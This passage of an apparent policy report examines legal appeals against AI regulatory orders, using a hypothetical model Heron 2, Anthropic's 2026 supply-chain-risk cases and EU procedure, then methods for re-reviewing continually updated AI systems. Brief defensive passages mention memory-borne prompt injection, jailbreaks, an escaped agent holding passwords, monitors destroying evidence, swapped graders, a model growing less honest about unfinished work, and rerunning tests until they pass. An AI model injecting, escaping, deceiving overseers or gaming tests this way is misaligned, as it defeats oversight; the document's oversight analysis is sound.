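Suppose the agency approves Heron 2 and an association of hospitals thinks the approval is reckless. To sue in federal court, the association needs standing. It must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the decision caused and that a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though it has also accepted a substantial risk in some cases. A slightly higher chance of a cyberattack, which every hospital in the country shares, may not be enough.

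A small risk can be enough for standing to sue if it can be quantified. In a 2006 case, the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Each person's added lifetime risk of skin cancer was estimated at about 1 in 200,000 or somewhat higher. The court accepted that the organisation had standing because, with roughly 490,000 members, at least two would probably develop the disease. No current test of an AI model gives the hospitals a comparable estimate.

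Nuclear law lets more people challenge an approval. Anyone whose interest a reactor licence may affect can request a hearing, and the American regulator generally presumes that people living within 50 miles qualify. An AI model has no comparable group of nearby residents. Almost everyone is exposed to it in much the same way, so each person's objection looks like a general complaint about policy.

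The association is worse off if the agency does nothing. American courts presume that they may not review an agency's choice not to enforce a law, and they can compel only a specific action that the law requires. If Marlow approves its own release, there is no agency decision to appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

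A developer can usually contest a refusal, because the refusal names it and costs it money. An official who expects a lawsuit only after a refusal has a reason to approve. A law could correct this by specifying who may contest an approval, such as the outside evaluators who tested the model, the author of the dissent report and organisations accredited in advance. EU environmental law already lets qualifying organisations ask an EU institution to reconsider certain acts, and then go to court.

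Objectors could also abuse such a right to delay a rival or a technology they dislike. The law could require them to file one joint appeal within ten days and to identify evidence that the reviewer missed. Waiting ten days would cost Marlow $20 million. That is reasonable before Marlow publishes a model's weights, but hard to justify each time it adds a customer group.

### Finding a decision to appeal

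Most challenges to federal agencies in the United States rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute on how agencies decide and how courts review them. Unless another statute provides for review, the challenger needs a "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear*, a 1997 Supreme Court case, an action is final if it meets both parts of a test:

1. It completes the agency's decision-making, so it is not tentative or an intermediate step.
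2. It determines rights or obligations, or has legal consequences.

The order to withdraw Heron 2 meets both parts. A draft test report does not meet the first, and a letter inviting Marlow to discuss the results meets neither.

A decision's effect matters more than its form, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Department of Defense's current name for itself) showed in 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, then announced on social media that no military contractor could do business with the company, and directed his department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

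*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that Hegseth's ban on contractors was final because he had stated the department's position and demanded immediate compliance, even though he issued the ban in a post and had no legal power to impose it. The court found no final action by five other agencies, including NASA. These agencies had taken steps to comply with the president's instruction but had not clearly reached their own decisions.

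A voluntary arrangement may leave nothing to appeal. If an official working under Executive Order 14409 asks Marlow to wait, Marlow has no obligation to comply. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. Such pressure is hard to challenge unless the threat is in writing. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech. A developer relying on that case would have to prove the coercion and show that protected speech was at stake.

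Marlow could at least ask the official to confirm in writing whether it may release the model on a given date. If the official agreed, Marlow could proceed with less fear of reprisal. A written refusal would be easier to challenge than a telephone call.

### How American courts judge an order

Under the APA, a court sets aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. A decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency:

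- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise

The agency's claim that customers could use Heron 2 to attack hospitals might fail the third test if the agency's file showed that the testers had an old copy of the model. The judge would not decide whether Heron 2 was safe.

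A company can also argue that an order deprived it of liberty or property without a fair procedure. *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits, requires courts to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. Marlow stands to lose $38 million, and a single telephone call could reveal the mistake about the copy. The agency can easily give Marlow a day's notice if nobody is yet using Heron 2 in an attack, but if an attack is under way, it can act first and hear Marlow immediately afterwards.

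*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers such due-process concerns negligible for a licensing system, but advises regulators to define what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement begins. This view of the concerns is plausible for a licence with a normal application procedure. The 2026 cases described below suggest that rushed orders carry much more legal risk.

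#### The exception for export controls

De Mooy lists export controls among the fields that already give companies basic procedural rights, but those rights are limited. 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act's main export-control provisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not have brought an ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious claim against the June 2026 order that took its models offline.

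A company can still bring a constitutional claim, or argue that an official acted entirely outside the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court described the latter kind of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate throw in American football. The Commerce Department's rules also allow many affected companies to appeal within 45 days to an under secretary in the same department. The appeal does not suspend the original action unless the under secretary agrees, and the rules require a decision only within a reasonable time. For civil penalties, however, the act requires notice and a chance for a formal hearing first.

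#### Arguments that a model is speech

A developer might argue that a ban on releasing a model violates the First Amendment's free speech protections. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein*, a case from the 1990s in which a researcher challenged licensing rules for encryption software. Courts sided with him on source code, which people can read, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Weights mostly instruct a machine, so the argument for protecting them is weaker. A developer would reply that people also publish weights to share scientific knowledge.

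Even if the amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system with adequate procedures. They expect a law that classifies AI research to be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short fixed period. To block a film, a censor had to go to court, obtain a prompt ruling and prove that the film was not protected by the First Amendment. If courts treated AI models like films, a reviewer could not simply leave an application unanswered. Anthropic's draft bill is fairly similar, since it would make the Commerce Department ask a judge for a blocking order.

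### Anthropic's two cases

The Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court. It won in California on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September.

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper notice or chance to respond. The department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum, prepared one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. The memorandum's author was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, although the department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to a different official. The day after the department finalised the label, the author told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

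The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new model before installing it. The government did not dispute this evidence and later dropped its claim about live interference. The court concluded that notice would have let Anthropic clear up the misunderstanding before the decision. The case is a recent example of why an agency should show a developer its technical findings before acting on them.

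A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other label by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the court's reasons and how the statutes differ. The table compares the rulings.

| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
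| Does Anthropic fit? | No, open disagreement over a contract is not sabotage | Yes, it trained restrictions into Claude, and its motive is irrelevant |
| Less drastic measures | The secretary asserted there were none, but the record contained no analysis | The secretary could choose a "clean break" over reviewing each use |
| Hearing before the decision | Required, because the government had shown no urgency | Not required, because the need was urgent and Anthropic could respond afterwards |
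| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No, the department acted because of the contract dispute |
| Result | The court set the label aside and issued an injunction | The label stands |

The Washington and California courts differed on whether Anthropic fitted the definition because they were applying statutes with different wording. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the statute it applied. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that Congress had meant hostile or deceptive manipulation in both statutes.

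The courts' disagreement over urgency is harder to explain by wording. The D.C. Circuit noted that war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Lin had looked for a specific reason the department could not wait and found none. A developer therefore cannot count on a hearing before an order if officials can point to a crisis, even one the model did not cause.

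The courts also differed on whether a missed step matters. Judge Lin treated an error as harmless only if it clearly did not affect the procedure or the result. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit excused the missing procedure because a response would not have changed the secretary's mind. That standard protects a company least when an official has already decided, which is when the company most needs an independent appeal.

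Anthropic keeps its California victory, but the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes, the government "only had to win once". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

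Both cases concerned what the government and its contractors may buy. Neither court decided whether a model is speech or whether an agency could stop a training run. A judge might look more closely at an order that barred everyone from using a model, because the government would then be acting as a regulator rather than a customer.

### Appeals in the European Union

Under Article 94 of the EU's AI Act, model providers have the procedural rights set out in an earlier regulation on product safety checks. Before the European Commission imposes a measure, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. It must also state the exact grounds for the measure and explain the available remedies and their deadlines. In an urgent case, it may impose the measure first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

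The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision within two months of being notified, plus ten days the court's rules add for distance. It may argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. The court can annul the decision but cannot replace it with its own.

The provider must also show that the act it challenges has binding legal effects. A measure under Article 93 is formally a "request", so the Commission might argue that it is not binding. The provider has a good counterargument, that ignoring the request can lead to a fine, but courts have not settled the question because the provision is too new.

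People at risk from a model would find it very hard to bring such a case. Someone challenging a decision addressed to another party must usually show that it affects them directly and individually. In 1998 the EU's top court ruled that Greenpeace and residents of the Canary Islands could not challenge EU funding for power stations there, because the decision affected the residents in the same way as other local people. Under the AI Act, companies that build products on a general-purpose model may complain to the Commission about its provider, but a complaint does not oblige the Commission to restrict the model.

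Filing an annulment action does not suspend the decision. The provider has to apply separately for interim measures and show a plausible case, urgency, and a balance of interests in its favour. Financial loss rarely counts as urgent unless it threatens the company's survival, so Marlow's $38 million loss probably would not qualify. In an extreme case, the court's president can briefly suspend a decision before the Commission has replied.

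The EU courts review fines more fully than Commission decisions to take a model off the market. Under Article 101, they can set the amount themselves by cancelling, reducing or increasing the fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one. When the Commission takes a model off the market, the courts check only whether the decision was legal.

### A pause that ends before the hearing

Even an urgent lawsuit can be slow, as Anthropic's cases show. The department notified Anthropic on 4 March 2026, and Anthropic sued in both courts five days later. The table shows how Marlow's case would proceed at the same speed if it received its 19-day order on day 0. The Washington dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

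| Event in Anthropic's cases | Day |
|---|---|
| Anthropic files both cases | 5 |
| *Marlow's pause ends* | *19* |
| The California court grants a preliminary injunction | 22 |
| That injunction takes effect | 29 |
| The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the label | 35 |
| The D.C. Circuit hears argument | 76 |
| The California court gives its final ruling | 176 |
| The D.C. Circuit gives its ruling | 205 |

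Anthropic won its first injunction quickly, but DW reported that the judge delayed its effect by seven days so that the government could appeal. For Marlow, a victory that quick would still come ten days after the pause had ended. The EU would be no faster, since the ordinary comment period would take two weeks and a 19-day withdrawal would end about seven weeks before the deadline for filing an annulment action.

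Marlow therefore needs a remedy that works within days. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order almost at once, or suspend the agency's order with a stay. Courts weigh the chance of success, the harm to each side and the public interest. Judge Richard Posner expressed the core of that balance in 1986 as a formula for injunctions. In simple terms, the court should intervene if

P × A > (1 − P) × B

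where P is the chance that the challenger will win the case, A the harm to the challenger if the court does not intervene, and B the harm to the other side if it does.

Suppose Marlow reaches a judge on day 3 with a 60 per cent chance of winning. The remaining 16 days would cost it $32 million, so the left side is $19.2 million. If suspending the order creates a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss, B is $10 million and the right side is $4 million, so the judge should suspend the order. If the possible loss is $200 billion, the right side rises to $800 million and the judge should refuse to suspend the order.

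Judges rarely calculate like this, and the formula is flawed when the danger is to the public, because P measures whether the order was lawful, not whether Heron 2 is safe. If the agency skipped a required step but was right about the model, suspending its order would do harm even though Marlow deserved to win. A judge could instead keep the order in force until Marlow gets a hearing, and require the agency to hold that hearing within two days.

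Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They gave great weight to the public interest, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during a war.

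A fast appeal inside the agency may be more useful. If an official who had no part in the order ruled by day 5, a successful appeal would save Marlow 14 days, or $28 million. Even if only one appeal in four succeeded, an appeal would be worth $7 million on average, far more than it costs to write.

The remaining option is to seek a ruling after the pause has ended. American courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to stop, but they make an exception if orders of this kind are always too short to litigate and the same company can reasonably expect another. The government can't necessarily end a case by withdrawing its order either, because it must make clear that it will not repeat the conduct. The APA does not provide money damages, so Marlow would not recover its $38 million. The ruling would be useful mainly if Marlow or another developer received a similar order later.

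### Secret evidence and technical judgement

Agencies sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence from a company. If the testers found a new way to make Heron 2 attack hospitals, criminals could learn the method from a public file. But Marlow cannot answer evidence it has never seen, and a judge who reads the file without Marlow hears only the agency's side.

American courts treat classified and unclassified material differently. Judge Lin held that when the government has not shown urgency, it must disclose the unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before labeling a company a security risk. She relied partly on an August 2026 ruling for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. That court sent the listing back for a proper procedure but left it in force in the meantime. In Anthropic's case, the government put its whole file on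 the public docket, so secrecy could not explain why it had given no notice.

Britain uses special advocates for evidence that really is secret. These are security-cleared lawyers who read the file and argue for the excluded party. After reading it, they generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission. A special advocate might therefore be unable to ask Marlow's engineers the only question that matters, whether the testers had an old copy.

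A technical summary would work better here. The agency could disclose the copy's identifying code, the date of the test, the safeguards in use and the share of attempts that succeeded, while keeping the method secret. Security-cleared staff could read more. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance when the department labelled it a risk, so the department could have shown Anthropic's staff any classified evidence it had.

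Judges must also decide how far to trust an agency's technical judgement. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A judge is no better equipped than the agency to estimate how many criminals will misuse Heron 2. But an agency that expects deference has a reason to present ordinary mistakes as expert opinions.

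A judge can limit that by separating the forecast from the facts beneath it. For example, anyone with access can check which copy the testers used. The judge also decides what the statute means, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 when it ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. EU courts take a similar approach to complex economic assessments. They leave the Commission some discretion but check that its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and enough to support the conclusion. Judge Lin wrote that a finding with no articulable basis fails even under maximum deference.

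### Choosing a body to hear appeals

A legislature could send appeals about frontier models to the ordinary courts, a specialist tribunal or a second technical panel. The times below are estimates for a system that sets deadlines and has enough staff.

| | Ordinary court | Specialist tribunal | Second technical panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks for interim relief, months or years for a ruling | Two to six weeks | Two to five days |
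| Expertise | Strong on law and fair procedure | Lawyers and engineers decide together | Can repeat the test, but weak on law |
| Independence | Strong, since judges have secure posts | Depends on appointments and members' links to industry | Weak if the agency or company chooses and pays it |
| Question it answers best | Did the agency have the power? | Was the decision justified? | Was the test result right? |

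Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal shows how the middle option can work. It hears cases in panels of three, each with a legally qualified chair and two other members, who may be economists or accountants. An AI tribunal would have more trouble finding members, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them. It could borrow engineers from universities and government laboratories, and exclude anyone with a recent financial stake.

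The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company appeal a scientific dispute to a more senior official and aims to answer within 30 days. That is faster than a lawsuit but too slow for a 19-day pause, and the agency is still reviewing its own decision. A technical panel for AI appeals would have to be on call, and neither the agency nor the developer could have the power to remove members over a decision they disliked.

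The three bodies can also work in sequence. The panel would check the disputed facts within five days, the tribunal would decide whether to keep, change or cancel the order, and the courts would rule on legal and constitutional questions. In Marlow's case, the panel would repeat the hospital test on the copy that customers use. If the attack failed, the agency could lift the order in the first week. If the attack succeeded, Marlow could still ask a court whether the agency had the power to issue the order, but Heron 2 would stay offline during the case.

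## Reviewing systems that are updated continually

Marlow's appeal depended on which copy of Heron 2 the testers had used. This is harder to establish the longer a model has been on sale, because developers keep changing their models. If Marlow updates Heron 2 every two weeks, then a year after approval customers will be using a system that has changed 26 times, and the people who approved it may have seen none of the changes.

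### What can change after approval

An update need not involve new weights. Reviewers approve a whole system, and Marlow can change at least seven parts of it.

| Part | A change to Heron 2 | Evidence that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two more weeks of RL on programming tasks | Every earlier test result |
| Instructions | The standing text that guides its behaviour now tells it to finish tasks without asking | Tests of whether it seeks permission |
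| Tools | It gets a web browser | The claim that it cannot reach outside systems |
| Memory | It keeps notes from one session to the next | Tests that began each session afresh |
| Computing time per answer | It may work on a problem for ten hours instead of ten minutes | Capability scores |
| Safeguards | A cheaper classifier checks requests | Measured rates of misuse |
| Users | Schools join the 40 selected firms | The record of trouble-free use |

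Only the change to the weights requires training. An engineer can make several of the others in an afternoon by editing a settings file.

The parts also interact. Heron 2 with a browser but no memory forgets a malicious web page when the session ends. If it also has memory, it may save an instruction from that page and follow it a week later while working on something else. If each of the seven parts exists in three versions, there are 3^7, or 2,187, possible combinations, and no team will test them all.

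The risk can rise even when Marlow has changed nothing. For example, attackers may share a new jailbreak, or another company may alter a service that Heron 2 uses.

### Why a version number is a poor trigger

Marlow could give Heron 2 a browser and memory without changing its name, or rename it Heron 3 after correcting a spelling mistake. A rule that required review of each new version number would cover the spelling correction but not the browser and memory. It would also give Marlow a reason to call a large change 2.1. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI withheld, also had a minor version number.

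"New model" is not much better as a legal trigger. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider therefore doesn't have to register a new model every fortnight, but Heron 2 could change greatly without ever counting as a new model.

A list of the system's parts identifies it more reliably. Marlow can compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one character does, and attach the list to the approval. If testers had recorded the hashes, nobody would have argued about which copy they had. But a hash shows only that a file has changed, whether through a corrected comma or a new set of weights, so someone still has to decide which changes matter.

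### Approving again after a substantial change

The simplest method is to require a new approval when a change is large enough. Marlow describes the change, compares it with a legal definition and applies again if the change meets that definition. Customers keep using the old version until reviewers have examined the new one.

The EU's AI Act takes this approach to high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring and for deciding who receives public benefits. Under the act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the act's requirements or changes its intended purpose. Once these duties apply, a substantially modified system will need a new conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this check itself.

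Heron 2 is a general-purpose model, so other rules apply. A hospital supplier that retrains it might become the provider of a new model and take on legal duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Heron 2's training took about 6 × 10^25 operations, so the supplier would have to use more than 2 × 10^25, which is more than the first Heron's entire training took. If the original model has systemic risk and the supplier cannot find out its figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations instead. A supplier that does become a provider has duties only for its modification.

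This test has the advantage that a supplier can apply it before starting work. But like the operation counts discussed earlier, it measures effort rather than danger. If someone removed Heron 2's refusals with 10^21 operations, they would use one sixty-thousandth as many operations as the original training, far below the threshold.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The act doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this, and the section on model reports refers to "material" changes but gives no numerical threshold. Companies that set their own thresholds can adapt them to their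 products, but they can also set them too high. No one has to approve the report, and a developer may publish it on the day of release.

SB 53 does count cumulatively in one respect, since operations used in later training are added to the total that determines whether a model falls under the act. Heron 2 is below the threshold of 10^26 operations, but would pass it if Marlow's subsequent RL runs used more than 4 × 10^25 operations in total.

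### Approving a plan for future changes

Makers of medical software have the same difficulty. A program that looks for cancer in photographs of skin improves as it learns from more photographs, and a full application for each improvement would delay better diagnoses. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative in which the agency approves a plan for changes together with the device.

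It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes that it intends to make.
2. It writes a protocol for them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way it will deliver updates.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
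5. The manufacturer makes each planned change, tests it according to the protocol and, if it passes, releases it without another application.

Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in December 2022. According to the 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, they are for changes that would otherwise need a new application, and they may cover software that retrains itself automatically. A change outside the plan generally needs FDA review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

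The plan has to be narrow. Otherwise a company could list every change it might ever want and get permission for all of them. In draft guidance for medical devices generally, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the FDA wanted "only a few, specific modifications" that a manufacturer can test.

Marlow's plan might allow it to retrain Heron 2 against newly discovered jailbreaks. Marlow could release the new version if it refuses at least 95 per cent of 2,000 forbidden requests, wrongly refuses no more than 1 per cent of ordinary ones, and scores within ten points of the approved version on a hacking test. The plan would not cover adding a browser.

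Such a plan is riskier for Heron 2 than for the skin program, which has one job that doctors can measure how well it does. Heron 2 has thousands of uses, and training it to refuse more requests might make it less honest about unfinished work. A protocol that tested only refusals would miss this. Marlow's plan therefore needs a broad set of tests that every update must pass, covering even behaviour that the engineers did not mean to change.

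The AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. If the provider specified the changes in its original assessment and documented them, they do not count as a substantial modification. The act has no equivalent for general-purpose models because it does not require anyone to approve them.

### Screening each change with fixed questions

The operator of a nuclear power station cannot list in advance every change it may need to make over 40 years. American operators therefore screen each change under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59. They compare the change with the station's safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen and why its equipment is expected to cope with them.

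The operator first determines whether the change affects a safety function, the way staff control it, or the analysis supporting it. Removing something counts as a change. If the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence, the operator needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) consent. If not, the operator applies the eight criteria in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. The table paraphrases the criteria and gives a possible parallel for Heron 2.

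| The change would | A parallel for Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent | A new wording of its instructions makes jailbreaks succeed more often |
| Make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | A cheaper monitor misses more alerts |
| Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | An escaped agent would now hold passwords to customers' systems |
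| Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | Marlow removes the second barrier, so a failure of the first matters more |
| Create the possibility of a new type of accident | Memory allows a web page to influence later sessions |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result | The monitor can now delete files as well as raise alerts, so a fault could destroy evidence |
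| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Agents may work for longer without supervision than the approval allows |
| Depart from the method of analysis used to show that the plant is safe | Marlow replaces the grader that scored the original safety tests |

If any answer is "yes", the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making the change. Otherwise, it may proceed but must record its reasons in a written evaluation. It sends the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months.

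This method separates small changes from dangerous ones better than a single word like "substantial". The last criterion is especially useful for AI because a company can make a worse model look better by changing the test.

But the criteria depend on a thorough safety analysis. Engineers have already estimated how often nuclear accidents will happen, so a nuclear operator can judge whether a change makes one more frequent. Nobody has reliable estimates for most AI accidents. Listing the accidents is also difficult. If Marlow's list contains five precise accidents, almost every new function will need consent because it could cause a sixth. A list with one vague entry, such as "misuse", covers so much that hardly any accident will count as new.

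The reporting interval would also have to be shorter. Marlow makes 52 updates in 24 months, so most of those versions would already have been replaced by the time a reviewer read the summary.

The NRC wants to loosen the rule. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a proposal that would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them make some changes of method without the NRC review now required, if they had an acceptable programme for checking the new methods and their uncertainty. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC expected its commissioners to consider the final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Marlow should keep the stricter version for changes to its tests, because it would have much less data for checking a new method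 than reactor operators, who have decades of it.

### Letting approvals expire

The remaining method is to set an expiry date on approval, which works even if nobody notices a change. Reviewers approve Heron 2 for six months, and permission then ends unless they renew it. At renewal, they examine the current system, its incidents and any new attacks. This lets them review together many small changes that each seemed harmless.

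The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps companies show compliance with the AI Act, contains a mild form of this. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think this justification no longer holds, for example because further training, new tools or more computing time have materially changed what the model can do. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish updating the report before it puts the changed model on the market.

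The code also calls for an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models. OpenAI says it decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It considers one unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed.

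The exception for an imminent successor saves work, but customers may keep using the old model for a year after the new one appears. The deadline for updating the report serves as a reminder to review the model again, since missing it does not take the model off the market, whereas an approval that expires stops the activity.

Standing instructions to AI agents need an expiry date and a named owner. Rosenbacke and colleagues would list both in a register, along with a one-line purpose for each agent, and would allow the agent only the permissions that its purpose requires. A monitoring system separate from the agent would record the agent's actions. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide.

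The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal would end the expiry date on early permits for reactor sites and double the length of operating licence renewals from 20 to 40 years, according to Nuclear News. The agency points out that most American reactors already run beyond 40 years under programmes for managing their ageing. Longer terms may be reasonable for reactors because inspectors can follow how steel and concrete age. Reviewers have no comparable reason to wait when an AI model changes every two weeks.

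The methods differ most clearly when they meet the same event.

| Event | New approval after a substantial change | Pre-approved plan | Screening questions | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow retrains Heron 2 against new jailbreaks | Goes ahead if Marlow considers it minor | Goes ahead if it passes the agreed tests | Goes ahead with a written evaluation if every answer is "no" | Goes ahead |
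| Marlow adds a browser | Waits if the definition covers tools | Needs a new application | Waits, because a new type of accident is possible | Goes ahead until the renewal date |
| Attackers find a jailbreak | No review, because Marlow changed nothing | No review unless the plan includes monitoring | No review | Reviewers consider it at renewal |

No single method deals well with all three events.

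### Small steps away from the approved version

Suppose reviewers must examine Heron 2 again if its score on a hacking test rises by 10 points or more. Marlow then releases updates that each raise the score by 4 points. Whether these updates trigger another review depends on the baseline, the approved version that reviewers compare later versions with.

| Update | Score | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the approved version |
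|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 40 | – | – |
| 1 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 52 | 4 | 12, so review begins |
| 10 | 80 | 4 | 40 |

If Marlow compares each update with the one before it, the rule never triggers a review, even though the score has doubled by the tenth update. If Marlow compares each update with a fixed baseline instead, review begins at the third update. The moving comparison can fail without anyone acting in bad faith, because each engineer sees a modest improvement on last month's model.

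The two American systems handle drift differently. Under the nuclear rule, the safety analysis report includes changes the operator has already made, so the reference document changes with the plant. The eCFR states that this covers changes made since the report's last formal update. Drift is less of a danger there because reactors change slowly and engineers recalculate known quantities. In medicine, a manufacturer may seek clearance for a new device by comparing it with one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the version that existed before any changes were made under that plan.

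Once Heron 2 is 12 points above a fixed baseline, every later update also exceeds the limit. Marlow should therefore set a new baseline after each full review, but not at any other time.

When scores are high, a trigger based on the failure rate works better than one based on points. A model that scores 94 out of 100 cannot gain 10 points, but if it improves to 98, it fails a third as often. Its success rate on a 20-step attack of the kind described earlier would rise from 29 to 67 per cent.

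### More updates than one team can review

Marlow makes 26 updates a year. If a full review of each takes one team three weeks, reviewing them all would take 78 team-weeks. One team working all 52 weeks of the year could review about 17 updates. The other nine would go unreviewed or wait until the following year, when there would be 26 more to review.

A second team would provide enough hours, but it would not solve the timing problem. A new version appears every two weeks and a review takes three, so if updates go out immediately, each review ends a week after customers have moved to another version. If Marlow held each update until its review ended, customers would get every improvement three weeks late, including repairs to safeguards.

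Sorting the updates is more useful than adding people. Suppose 20 of the 26 updates fall within an approved plan and need three working days each to confirm the test results, which takes 12 team-weeks. The other six need a full review, which takes 18 team-weeks. One team can manage the total of 30 team-weeks, but the saving depends on Marlow having classified the 20 updates correctly.

### Testing until something passes

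Frequent updates also give a company many chances to pass a test. Suppose an unsafe version of Heron 2 has a 5 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck. If Marlow makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

or 64 per cent. The reviewers see one successful test and conclude that the chance of error is 5 per cent. They would need to know about the 19 failures to interpret it.

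This can happen without fraud. Tests also fail models that are safe. If each safe update has a 5 per cent chance of failing, then over 26 updates there is a 74 per cent chance of at least one false failure. Engineers learn to rerun failed tests because the failure often disappears, and they may then do the same when the failure is genuine.

Marlow can reduce the chance of approving an unsafe update by requiring each update to pass two separate tests in the same attempt. If the results are independent, an unsafe version passes both 0.25 per cent of the time, and the chance of a mistaken pass over 20 attempts is 5 per cent. The true figure will be higher because the tests will share some weaknesses and engineers learn from each failure what the tests measure. An outside body should therefore keep some test questions that the engineers never see.

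The software that runs the tests should log every attempt automatically. Marlow should also write down the pass mark and the permitted number of attempts before it starts testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw the same lesson from medical trials, in which researchers state in advance what will count as success.

### Two clocks and review debt

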